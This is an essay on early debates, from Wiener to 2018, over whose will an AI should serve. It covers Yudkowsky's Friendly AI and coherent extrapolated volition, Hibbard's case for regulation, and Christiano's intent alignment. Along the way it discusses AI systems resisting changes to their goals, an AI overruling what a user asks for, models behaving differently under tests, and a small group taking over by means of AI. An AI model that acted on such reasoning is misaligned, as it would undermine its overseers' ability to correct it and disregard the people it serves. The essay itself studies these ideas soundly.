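# Whose Will Should an AI Serve? Answers Given Before 2018

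## The question of whose will an AI serves

An artificial intelligence that follows instructions acts on someone's behalf. Economists call that person or group the agent's principal, so the question of whose will an AI should serve is about who its principal should be. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), touched on this question around 1950. Between 2001 and 2017, a handful of writers answered it more fully. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, proposed that an AI act on what humanity would want after more knowledge and thought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the subject into two agency problems, and the founders of the AI company OpenAI worried that one person might end up in control of the technology.

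If engineers built a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, and it always obeyed its owner and never misread an instruction, the resulting world would still be very different depending on who the owner was. The owner might be a businessman who paid for the work, the government of a large country, or an international body in which every state has a vote. Suppose each ordered the machine to make the world safe from war. The businessman might decide that the surest way is for nobody but him to have weapons. The government might disarm its rivals and keep its own army. The members of the international body might disagree about what "safe" means, and the machine would then have to wait for them or follow the majority.

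Discussions of such cases tend to conflate three questions: whose wishes count, which of their wishes count, and who decides the first two. The second question arises because a person's orders, present preferences and considered wishes can differ.

Say the businessman owns mines and orders the machine to double their output. He would rather not poison the river his town drinks from but did not think to mention it, so his preferences already differ from his words. If he learned more and thought longer about how little the extra money would do for him, he might want to close the mines altogether, though he does not want that now. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what a person would want after correcting errors of fact and reasoning. Even with the same man as principal, a machine that serves his volition could leave the ore in the ground while one that serves his orders digs it up.

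The question of who decides is the easiest to overlook. A proposal can count many people's wishes even if only a few people decided whose wishes to count, or the reverse. If engineers build a machine to weigh the wishes of everyone alive, they alone have chosen the method of weighing and chosen to leave out future generations and animals. A parliament, by contrast, could vote by a proper procedure that the machine should obey only the president.

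### Why the choice might be permanent

Several early writers thought that a superintelligence, unlike most powerful tools, might never change hands. They reasoned that an AI about as good at AI research as its makers could improve its own design, that the improved version could do the same work faster, and that a project with a lead of a few months might soon be impossible to catch. Bostrom called a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage."

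Whoever held such an advantage could stop rival projects before they caught up. Their domination would also be harder to end in the usual ways. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse, defect or do the job badly. A ruler whose machines did that work would need far fewer of them. An AI that pursues a fixed goal also has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, since it would be less likely to achieve it after the change. If its builders specified the wrong principal, or misstated the right principal's wishes, they might not be able to correct the mistake.

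This argument depends on one project winning. If several projects reach similar abilities at about the same time, the outcome depends more on laws, bargains and competition among them than on any one project's choice of principal. Someone who expects slow progress and many competing projects therefore has less reason to treat the first builder's choice as final. The argument also doesn't establish which principal would be best. It does make the choice more important, which explains why people argued about who should own such a machine before one existed.

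### Wiener's two warnings

People feared a player whom nobody could beat before they had a term for it. In *Cybernetics*, published in October 1948, Wiener wrote that some people hoped the new field would improve our understanding of society by enough to outweigh what it added to the concentration of power. He called this "a very slight hope". On 28 December, the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* published a review of the book by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian with a strong interest in logic. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the very first articles on the new computers in the general press. Almost no machines that we would now call computers existed at the time. Dubarle grouped calculators, anti-aircraft predictors, chess-playing machines and machines for running banks together as devices that gather and process information, and asked what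 such devices might do once they were applied to human affairs.

Dubarle's answer was the *machine à gouverner*, the governing machine. It would collect data on things like production and the market, combine them with the average psychology of the population, and work out the most probable course of events. He then treated government as a game in John von Neumann's mathematical sense, with players choosing strategies against one another. The machine would make the state the best-informed player at every level and the only one able to coordinate all the partial decisions. The state could then make every other player choose between ruin and planned cooperation, without using violence from outside the game. This is very close to a decisive strategic advantage, held here by a state because it has better information.

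Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. He argued that people change the rules of their game while they play it, and pointed to the failure of the Gallup poll in the 1948 American election. He thought prediction would be stable only if a skilled player exploited the ignorance of the masses, or if people had enough good will to hand their decisions to one or a few players with arbitrary privileges. By September 1950, Triclot recounts, he was more doubtful still and was assuring readers of the journal *Esprit* that there was plenty of time to think about the machine.

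Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted the review at length. In the revised edition of 1954, he worried that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use such machines, which were helpless by themselves, to gain more control over everyone else. He dismissed the fear that the governing machine might win "autonomous control over humanity" for itself, because it was far too crude and had less than a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose. Political leaders might also gain control without the machines, through techniques just as indifferent to what people are capable of. He believed that something similar was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, through a mechanical way of making policy and a group of men who thought that way. He extended the point to bureaus, armies and corporations, which he called machines of flesh and blood.

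This first warning is about controllers, meaning the people who own an AI project and the people who build the AI for them. It applies even when the machine works correctly. The first edition of the book was, if anything, more political than the revision. Steve Heims, who introduced a 1989 reprint, reports that in 1950 Wiener criticised organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, then presented the whole book as a protest against an inhuman use of human beings.

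Ten years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) worried instead that people may not always be able to step in and correct a machine, because it can produce things its makers did not put into it. His evidence came from programs that played checkers. Some of them adjusted their strategy by studying past games, and after 10 to 20 hours they could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. Their makers could no longer follow all the steps by which the programs reached a move. Machines also act much faster than people, so criticism may come only after the damage is done.

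Wiener gave two examples of what could go wrong. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with a huge stock of unsold bottles that he discovers six months too late. A machine that learns to wage nuclear war must learn from war games, because getting the experience from a real war would wipe people out. If the scoring of the games differs from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points with a strategy that destroys the country. He concluded that if we use a machine that we "cannot efficiently interfere" with once we have started it, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

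That sentence became a standard quotation in the literature on AI. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes it near the start as an early statement of the problem of aligning AI with human values. It omits the middle clause, where Wiener gives as his reason that the action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the information to intervene in time.

The two warnings differ in who gets hurt. The bottle factory ruins its owner, the principal whom the machine was supposed to serve. In the warning about a "block of human beings", the principals get what they want and the rest of humanity is harmed. Solving the problem of 1960 would therefore not solve the problem of 1950, and might well make it worse, since a group that wants to rule over others would benefit from a machine that carries out its purposes faithfully. The famous sentence refers to the purpose "we"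 really desire, but the article does not specify who "we" are.

Wiener held both worries at once for at least part of the 1950s, since the 1954 edition of the book also contains a passage about machines that learn and then make decisions their owners would never have made. But the worries are distinct, and people who cite him on AI usually mean the later one.

Wiener's 1960 article also challenges the idea of a perfectly obedient superintelligence. He compared intelligent machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be both clever enough to help and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He imagined that learned Greek slaves must often have run the affairs of duller Roman owners. If he is right, the case of the three owners could never arise, and one would have to ask whether a superintelligence serves anyone's will before asking whose. One possible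 reply is that the Greek had his own aims before he was enslaved, whereas engineers might build an AI with no aim except to serve. Even then, an owner who cannot follow the machine's reasoning has to rely on the machine to explain it.

### Why the early debate ends in 2018

For most of the period from 2001 to 2017, writers on AI risk argued about whom an AI should serve and whether it would serve them faithfully without separating the two questions, and they often used the same name for both. A definition that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, published on 7 April 2018 helped to separate them. He called an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This property is now usually called intent alignment.

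The definition requires only that A try to do what H wants. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A still counts as aligned. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill, and it treats working out which thing is right as a separate problem. Christiano admitted that "what H wants" was a very imprecise phrase, and he counted making it precise as part of alignment, so the definition partly addresses which wishes count. It leaves open whose wishes count, because H can stand for the businessman, the government or the international body.

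Christiano noted that he had earlier placed this problem under "AI control", following Bostrom, and had kept "alignment" for building AI systems that share human preferences or values. He switched to "alignment" after some people objected to "control". In the discussion that followed his note, he dated the switch to 2017 and traced it to a suggestion that "alignment" should name the second of Bostrom's agency problems, which is how to get a superintelligence to serve the project that builds it.

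Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, objected to the narrower definition. He argued that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had used "alignment" first and more broadly, to include helping people understand their own values better. He feared that whatever the narrow definition left out would come to look less important. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to quietly demote a line of research, but he thought that most actual work already fitted the narrow meaning. He considered his definition basically the same as the institute's early formula, which called a system that reliably pursues beneficial goals "aligned with human interests".

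The two formulas may well be equivalent for an engineer, but they differ on the choice of principal, because "human interests" at least suggests humanity as a whole, while H does not specify anyone. There is still a good case for the narrow term. If nobody can build an AI that tries to do what its operator wants, it hardly matters how wisely anyone picks the operator, and a separate problem deserves a separate name. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) later took up the omitted part as a separate question, distinguishing direct alignment, with the operator's goals, from social alignment, with society's goals, which counts the welfare of everyone the system affects.

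## The 2001 Friendly AI design and Bill Hibbard's political objection

One early answer was that an AI should not serve the will of its builders. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a design meant to arrive at the same morality whichever team built it. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the nearly book-length text on 15 June 2001. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for AIs that benefit people and do not harm them, including AIs that have improved themselves far beyond the human level. The common questions at the end of the text include who he was to decide what "Friendliness" is, and his answer begins "Absolutely nobody!"

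By his standard, a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if one programmer had described it wrongly, and a "truly perfect" one would do so even if every programmer had.

In a mailing-list message headed *Re: QUES: CFAI*, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that he had meant the book to answer how to "make sure that it doesn't matter who the programmers are". Some readers had thought it was mainly about how to stop AIs from turning on humans. He gave two reasons for his concern. First, an AI might have effects that never end, so if small differences between programmers changed the outcome, their flaws would become permanent. Second, a small team that builds such an AI stands in for all of humanity, and if it ties the AI to its own moral views, it steals something that belongs to everyone. He therefore proposed a test, which he half-jokingly called the Law of Programmer Symmetry, that a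 team should use only a method it would be comfortable seeing a different team use.

### The programmers' statements as evidence

Yudkowsky called an AI's final aims its "supergoals". An AI that is certain of its supergoals has the usual reason to resist changes to them. If it has three and its programmers try to delete one, it predicts that the deletion would leave only two fulfilled.

His remedy was to make the AI uncertain about what its goal is. "Friendliness" would name something outside the AI, as "sky" does, and the AI's goal system would hold only its current best description of that thing. He called this external reference semantics. If a programmer typed that action X is Friendly, the AI would treat the statement as evidence from someone who probably knows something about Friendliness, rather than as a command to adopt X as a goal.

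Yudkowsky illustrated this with 100,000 imaginary cases, in which the AI starts out 90% confident that X is Friendly:

| | Programmer says "Friendly" | Programmer says "unFriendly" | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly (90,000 cases) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly (10,000 cases) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

The AI treats a programmer's statement as strong but fallible evidence. If the programmer says that X is Friendly, 72,100 cases remain possible, and X really is Friendly in 72,000 of them, so the AI's confidence rises to 99.86%. If the programmer says that X is unFriendly, the AI becomes 99.9% sure that it is. Silence raises the AI's confidence that X is Friendly slightly, to 95.24%, because programmers are more likely to speak up about bad things than good ones.

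An AI of this kind also has a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If an action has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, the action has only an 81% chance of being Friendly. If the AI cut its programmers off, it would lose its best way of improving the description.

The programmers cannot make themselves more credible by insisting that they are trustworthy, since untrustworthy people would insist too. If the AI reads about human nature and concludes that there is a 0.2% chance that its programmers overstate everything, it cannot be more than 99.8% confident in anything they tell it. A deliberate lie does much more damage than an honest mistake, because a programmer who lied about one thing may also have lied about the methods for catching lies. The AI might then have to throw out nearly everything it had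 learned.

### From one programmer's morals to shared ones

So far the AI has learned only what a few programmers think. Yudkowsky then proposed that it ask why they think so. He called anything that produces or changes a moral judgement a "shaper". A shaper can be a principle, such as equality, or something more basic, such as the habit of asking for reasons. Suppose a programmer says that A is moral, and the AI finds that she reached this view through shaper B and a false belief C. It can keep B, replace C with the true belief D, and draw a new conclusion, E.

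His example of a bias is a programmer who wants a Friendly AI to give half weight to the requests of everyone whose surname begins with P. A young AI might believe her. A more mature one would look for her reasons, and she might say that these people give 90% of all mime performances and deserve what they get. Her answer relies on a rule that nearly everyone uses in moral arguments, that treating someone exceptionally requires something exceptional about them. Yudkowsky called this rule "moral symmetry". In this example it is shaper B, and the claim about mime is belief C. If the AI finds that people with P surnames perform no more mime than anyone else, her own rule does not justify the exception, so the AI keeps the rule and counts the requests equally.

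She might instead say that she would just be miserable in a world where those people were her equals. There is no false belief to correct in that case, so the AI needs another filter. Yudkowsky divided the human mind into three layers:

- The panhuman layer holds the complex mental equipment that at least 99% of people share.
- The Gaussian layer, named after the bell curve, holds the differences in degree, such as how strongly a person feels a certain emotion.
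- The personality layer holds an individual's own beliefs and ideas.

The AI's final morality should rest on the first two layers and take nothing from the programmer's personality layer. Her dislike of people whose surnames begin with P is part of her personality, so the final morality should exclude it.

To find the shared morality, the AI would lay the panhuman layers of all people on top of one another. Selfish drives would mostly cancel out, because each favours a different person, while altruistic ones would add up. Yudkowsky compared the difference to that between ordinary light and a laser. He also described a boy who wants all of a candy bar and a girl who wants to split it evenly. A compromise between their demands would give the boy three-quarters, but Yudkowsky held that the fair split is still half and half. Likewise, if 95% of humanity thinks equal shares are fair, and each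 of the other 5% thinks it fairer to get the whole solar system, the 5% do not change the result.

In his 2002 message, Yudkowsky explained how an AI might move from relying on one programmer to drawing on humanity as a whole. It first copies her final judgements, then models the thoughts behind them. Most of these thoughts are peculiar to her, but one ingredient may be an emotion that all humans have, such as joy in helping others. The AI replaces her level of this emotion with a typical or very high one and works out what moral philosophy would result. If the programmers recognise the result as more altruistic than their own views, the AI can start to consider their statements moral because those statements are altruistic, rather than valuing altruism because the statements pointed to it.

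The design works only if several things go right. The AI must become good at philosophy before it becomes dangerous, and Yudkowsky would not have been surprised if a young AI's moral guesses were useless. Until it matures, the AI has to rely on the ethics of its programmers. They must be honest with it and give it, from the start, the aim of converging on shared morality and a distrust of circular reasoning. People must also have enough in common for a shared morality to exist. Yudkowsky did not require perfect agreement, as long as any remaining arbitrary choices made very little difference to anyone compared with what everybody gained.

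The programmers also keep more influence than the design's purpose suggests. They judge whether a changed philosophy is an improvement, and they decide when the AI's judgement has overtaken theirs and they can let it go. If they all had the same prejudice, they might approve the wrong steps. Combining people's minds doesn't cancel out every bad tendency either. If most people distrust the same small minority, their distrust adds up just as altruism does. The decision to ground morality in the shared layers is also itself a moral one. A religious person might say that her faith is the most important thing about her, but Yudkowsky's scheme puts it in the personality layer. He doubted that anything in that layer would affect the outcome, and proposed a majority vote if it did.

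### Hibbard's critique of May 2003

The design could only work for programmers who wanted to follow it, and Yudkowsky did not think governments should force the others to. In the book's chapter on policy, he argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to get Friendliness right. He thought Congress would probably pick rules that sounded safe, such as unbreakable laws for robots, and would make things worse. He compared enforcement to a law requiring programmers to write modular code (code in well-separated parts). Programmers who did not understand modularity would write code that only looked modular.

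Bill Hibbard, who wrote scientific visualisation software at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, thought this was a fundamental error. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) responded to the Singularity Institute's short recommendations based on the 2001 design. He argued that researchers would not choose the values of the most powerful AIs. Such AIs would run on $5 billion computers rather than a researcher's $5,000 desktop, and the computers' owners would choose the values, which meant profit for corporations and political and military power for governments. Even if well-meaning individuals had the key ideas, wealthy organisations would read them in the open literature, hire the people or buy the work. A government might also seize the research and forbid publication, as Hibbard said had happened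 with cryptography in the 1970s.

Hibbard also objected that the guidelines told the AI to rely on what was "valid" and "good" and to correct what was "mistaken" without rigorously defining these terms. He could not find definitions in the book either. An owner could therefore define them to suit its own interests. The full definition of Friendliness had a similar gap, because an AI would have to be superintelligent to separate the three layers in most people's minds. Until then, its values would be whatever the programmers or their employers had put in. Finally, Hibbard thought that Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence gave too much weight to reasoning about probabilities and too little to learning from experience.

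Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement could protect everyone's interests, by getting democratic governments to regulate the values of AIs and set up an agency to inspect them. He had in mind rules like those for cars, household chemicals and pollution.

The complaint about ownership is the more serious of the two. Yudkowsky could in principle have tightened his definitions, but even a perfect definition would not stop an owner from ignoring it. His method made the result independent of the programmers only if they chose to use the method.

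### "There is nothing to fight over"

Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He extended Hibbard's warning about trusting the good intentions of individuals to "the good intentions and competence of governments". He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the real problem is that someone may do it by accident.

He then argued that there is "nothing to fight over". Women and black people could not vote in the United States at the start of the twentieth century, and future people will probably consider us barbarians too. In his view, one civilisation fixing the values of the next billion years would be as unfair as one person doing so. A Friendly AI therefore needs the human ability to improve morally, and its builders should give it that ability by a fair method that represents the whole species. He argued that builders who commit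 to this have nothing left to adjust in favour of one group.

Hibbard worried about builders who would not commit to giving an AI a representative set of values. Yudkowsky replied that such people could not succeed. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI any chosen set of values would also know how to give it a representative set. The hard part was finding a design that worked, and fair methods would be easy to find after that. He found it hard to believe that a person who understood morality deeply enough to build a working AI would use it for something "so small and mean" as a company's profits. Anyone who understood less would get an AI that did something they had not intended, so people fighting over an AI's values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He thought the idea that AIs simply do as they are told was dangerous because it leads people to think the main issue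 is who gives the orders.

Yudkowsky admitted that his theory was incomplete. A finished version would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the information an AI receives and the computations it can perform. He also agreed that his guidelines could not stop anyone. They were for people who wanted to cooperate, and he saw no chance of forcing Friendliness on a builder who opposed it.

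Yudkowsky's reply uses the danger Wiener described in 1960, a machine with the wrong purpose, to dismiss the danger Wiener described in 1950, a group that uses machines to control everyone else. Yudkowsky assumes that nobody can make a powerful AI serve a narrow purpose without first understanding human morality in depth, and that whoever has this understanding will be generous. He gave reasons for the first assumption, but for the second he offered mainly his own disbelief and the remark that anyone able to build a Friendly AI would understand the value of cooperation. Many people understand morality well and still act selfishly. If engineers could also make an AI obey them without solving the whole of ethics, as intent alignment aims to do, the first assumption would fail too, and people would have good reason to fight over whose will the AI serves.

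Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected all of them. Hibbard (2003) went through the list in a message of 11 May under the same heading, and denied holding several of the assumptions.

| Assumption that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are just very powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term". Intelligence includes understanding long-term effects. |
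| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Power depends on computing and on efficient algorithms. Powerful organisations will get hold of the essential algorithms. |
| No AI rapidly improves itself, there is no "first" AI, and everyone's AI advances at about the same rate. | He did not recognise this as his view. His book discussed the training of young AIs and how AIs would evolve. |
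| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, and AI morality is an easy problem. | He never said that building safe AI is easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether its morality is safe. | It will not be simple, but governments already regulate the safety of nuclear plants. |
| Some features of AIs make a large difference to society, officials can understand them, and the conflict of interest over them matters more than the builders' greater competence. | AIs built for profit may empower their owners at everyone else's expense, and AIs built for military victory may kill many people. |

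Hibbard's own model was simpler than Yudkowsky's. He reasoned that an AI learns to do whatever satisfies its basic values, so designers should make it safe through those values. He wanted them to be simple measures of human happiness. The AI would build on them, as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. The AI's values would change as people's values changed.

### One enforceable regulation

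The argument continued for weeks on SL4, a mailing list about the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence would start to increase explosively. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, suggested that the main disagreement was about speed. If one project made a breakthrough and its AI improved itself very quickly, governments would have no time to act. If progress was gradual, regulation and careful review could help. Hibbard (2003), in a 26 May message, agreed that speed mattered. He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away and the singularity to follow years or even decades after that. He considered a ban on AI impossible to enforce and unregulated AI almost certain to be unsafe, so he saw regulation as the least bad option. He thought it could wait until somebody made a real breakthrough.

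On the same day, Yudkowsky challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would make a safe outcome more likely if a government tried to enforce it. He said none of them had yet done so.

In a message of 29 May, Hibbard (2003) drafted a rule, though he had no experience of regulation or law enforcement and expected professionals to improve on it. The rule covered any machine that learns and can perform more than a certain number of operations per second, which he guessed should be about 10^15. Human happiness had to be the machine's only initial value. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the machine would learn to bring about what this program recognised. Ordinary learning applications that needed more speed could apply for exemptions.

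Hibbard offered a strict and a looser way to enforce the rule. Under the strict one, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Chips above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit would detect when they were linked into a large cluster and stop working unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. The police would recruit informers among AI designers, and treaties would set up international inspectors like those for nuclear energy. The looser version also allowed licensed private projects, whose designers would have to prove to inspectors on their team that the machine complied. Hibbard listed cases that could defeat the scheme, such as an AI that reached human level with far less computing than he assumed.

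Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy the rule with a drug that made everyone look happy, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" (quoted in Hibbard 2003, reply of 30 May). He argued that the rule would seem to work until the AI was powerful enough to replace people, and by then it would be too late. In a message of 29 May, Yudkowsky (2003) also attacked the politics behind the rule, writing that there is "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress is dangerous because it cannot understand how little it knows. Hibbard saw contempt for ordinary people in such remarks. On the web page with his critique, he wrote that they reminded him of his arguments with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

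Hibbard's proposal was detailed enough to meet the challenge, since inspectors can count chips and visit large computing centres. But the value he wanted them to enforce was a bad one, for the reason Yudkowsky gave. In 2005 Hibbard replied that the objection was absurd, because a superintelligent machine would be better than we are at telling people from dolls. But the machine might know the difference and still make dolls, if dolls satisfied the program that defined its goal. Hibbard added that the machine must keep relearning how to recognise people and their happiness, but then somebody has to decide what counts as recognising them correctly, which is the kind of question he had criticised Yudkowsky for leaving open.

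The exchange therefore left open whether regulation could work. It showed that a government could fairly easily write a rule about computing power, but that nobody, including Yudkowsky, yet knew what the rule should require of the machine's goals. He had written on 10 May that he could not produce guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher understood enough to have written them.

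### Equality and open-source AI

Hibbard (2005) then offered a deeper reason for the public to care in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*. He argued that people have slowly been moving toward a society in which everyone has the same rights and duties, partly because they have social feelings such as sympathy and guilt, and partly because they are all about equally intelligent. Superintelligent machines would end this rough equality. A person can know about 200 others well, but such a machine might know everyone in the world and use that knowledge to predict and manipulate economies and governments. Intelligent weapons would also let a small group rule without needing citizens as soldiers.

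We have to accept human motives as evolution made them, but we can design those of machines. Hibbard wanted machines to value the long-term life satisfaction of all people. Borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls, he thought the machines should give priority to the least happy, partly to stop a majority from oppressing a minority. He expected hard cases, such as people whom nothing could make happy, and wanted these settled through politics. His main thesis was that the public needed to learn about intelligent machines and build a broad movement to regulate their design. He conceded that if machine intelligence increased explosively too soon after the first intelligent machines, there might not be time to do this before the people who controlled the machines also controlled the world.

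By then Yudkowsky had moved on to his next proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) wrote that this proposal dropped the undefined terms but still discounted politics. In June 2006, Yudkowsky was offering a newer chapter as the standard introduction to Friendly AI, according to an announcement quoted in a mailing-list reply by Hibbard (2006). Hibbard (2006) was still asking about enforcement in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He asked whether the Singularity Institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how it would enforce its design except through government.

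Hibbard's later proposal, *Open Source AI*, treats the problem as one of agency. Experts often act for people who cannot do the work themselves, as legislators do for voters and managers for shareholders, but they may serve their own interests instead. Hibbard argued that the people who design and pay for superhuman AI are acting for all of humanity, whether they like it or not. He wanted the law to recognise this and require them to publish their designs, because transparency is the usual protection against corrupt agents. More readers would also find more errors. He doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly, but thought publication would help even if someone produced a proof, because proofs often contain mistakes.

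Hibbard admitted that malicious or incompetent people could use a published design, but hoped that competent and well-meaning people would stay ahead of them. To the objection that we keep the details of nuclear weapons secret, he replied that an elite with nuclear weapons has good reasons not to use them, because it would lose wealth and legitimacy in the destruction. An elite with superintelligent AI, he argued, could use it selfishly without those losses, and could also use it to stop anyone else from building their own.

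This is a good argument against secrecy but a weaker one for publishing everything, because inspectors or a court could examine a design without giving it to every potential attacker. Publication also does little for people who cannot afford the $5 billion computer in Hibbard's example. The founders of OpenAI faced a similar choice in 2015.

### The six assumptions and AI in 2026

Hibbard was largely right about who would own powerful AI. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that few organisations can pay for it, and several large companies now compete with broadly similar methods. This evidence favours his side on the assumption about computing power, although "proportional" is too strong and companies keep some of their methods secret. Yudkowsky also warned that enormous computing power might let people create AI without understanding it. That fear has partly come true,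 since developers today cannot fully explain how their largest models reach their answers.

Present AIs have features worth voting on, which also favours Hibbard. Companies decide what their models refuse to do, whose instructions take priority and whether armies may use them. Outsiders can understand many of these choices and often disagree with them. Yudkowsky had allowed for this in his reply of 10 May, where he said he might write off a program as ordinary politics if it had major social effects but could not rapidly improve itself. Whether a superintelligence would leave people anything to vote on remains undecided.

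The evidence favours Yudkowsky on whether anyone can make an AI do what they intend, and Hibbard agreed with him on this. Developers can train a model to follow most instructions and refuse many harmful ones, but models sometimes do things that nobody asked for. Developers did not need a theory of human morality to get this far. A company can make a model mostly obey the company's rules without first learning how to represent humanity. Yudkowsky's argument that there was nothing to fight over did not allow for this. Nobody knows whether this partial control would last in a much more capable system.

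Yudkowsky was also right to doubt that officials could look at a design and see whether it was safe. A modern model consists of billions of numbers or more, set by training, and even its developers cannot simply read its values from them. They have to test how it behaves, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Hibbard's position has some support, though less, because some governments have hired specialists who can run such tests. Legislatures have also shown that they can write a computing limit into law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The law uses this number to decide which developers have extra duties, but does not prescribe a goal for the machine. Hibbard's own limit of 10^15 operations per second would be far too low today, because a single high-end AI chip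 can exceed it in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

Calling AIs tools describes only part of what they do. People mostly use them for their own purposes, but AIs also carry out long tasks in which they choose many of the steps themselves. The word "short-term", which Hibbard objected to, fits these tasks badly.

The largest disagreement, over how fast AI would advance, is still unresolved. AI has advanced over years, with several developers close together, and no project has suddenly left the rest behind. So far this is closer to what Hibbard expected. But he too predicted an eventual explosive increase, and AI now does part of the research that produces the next AI. One of his reasons for expecting a long delay has also held up poorly. In 2003 he thought that a machine could not reason intelligently about horses unless it connected the word with how horses look, sound, smell and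 feel, but models that learned mostly from text can now reason intelligently about them.

In his book, Yudkowsky had also considered a future in which computing was so plentiful that making an AI Friendly would take most of the programmers' effort. A project that skipped this work would then finish first. He thought humanity might survive with ten leading projects but not with a hundred.

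## How coherent extrapolated volition combines people's wishes

In Yudkowsky's 2001 design, an AI would look for morality in the mental equipment that nearly all people share. Three years later he proposed that the AI instead work out what people would decide if they knew more and had thought for longer, and act wherever enough of their answers agreed. *Update to Friendly AI theory* (Yudkowsky, 2004) announced an essay on this idea, first titled "Collective Volition".

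*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is about what a superintelligence should do, not how to build one. Yudkowsky thought building one was the harder problem, and that if engineers got it wrong, it would hardly matter whose wishes they had meant the AI to serve.

### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A only because he mistakenly believes the diamond is there, when it is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A follows his decision without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B.

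Fred's wishes are harder to determine when he lacks more than one fact. Yudkowsky imagined him as a hunter-gatherer who is asked what code a Friendly AI should have. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and he might reject much of what his people believe while learning. He might not now recognise the man who would finally write the code. Yet some of his present wishes already apply. He has never heard of paperclips, but he would not want anyone to build an AI that covered the world in them.

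To find a volition, the AI needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky called a dynamic. Working from a model of Fred's mind, the AI would estimate what he would think if somebody gave him new knowledge, had him sit and think for a year, or let him grow up for another fifty. Yudkowsky introduced three rough measures of how far to trust the answer, and expected to replace them with something more elegant:

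- Spread is unpredictability. Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, with nothing the AI can work out today that would settle it.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred will not want the banana if he gets one, and will complain if he doesn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. At a short distance, as with box B, he would readily agree. At a medium distance he would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious. At a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

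Yudkowsky thought that a human friend should stay close to what a person says he wants. If Fred has heard the friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of running others' lives. Yudkowsky did not think the same rule was safe for a very powerful AI. He saw a genie that warns Fred his wish is deadly, and then grants it because Fred insists, as little better than a murderer. So the AI may sometimes overrule what a person asks for, and the outcome then depends almost entirely on how well it extrapolates what the person would want.

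### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky defined coherent extrapolated volition "in poetic terms", as a list of conditions on our wishes. Half the conditions describe how the AI should imagine people changing, and the rest describe what it should do with the wishes those people would then have.

The AI should ask what we would wish if we "knew more", which covers the case of the boxes. It should also suppose that we "thought faster", by which Yudkowsky also meant thinking better. In his example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would see and prefer a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

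The next condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred and that he invented the stated reason. Fred also believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. When the AI models a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan. The AI therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, at a medium distance.

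Under this condition, the AI sides with one part of Fred against another. The result is good because Fred wishes to be kinder. If a man wished he were more ruthless, his extrapolated self might be more ruthless. Yudkowsky guessed that most people have some yearning to be better, but he called his grounds for this "worthless reasoning" because they were only intuition.

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to suppose that we "had grown up farther together". People change one another's minds, and some of what makes them nicer comes from company, so the AI can't extrapolate each person in isolation and add up the results at the end. It has to model how people would influence each other along the way, but it may ignore influences that we would rather not have, such as the most appealing trash television.

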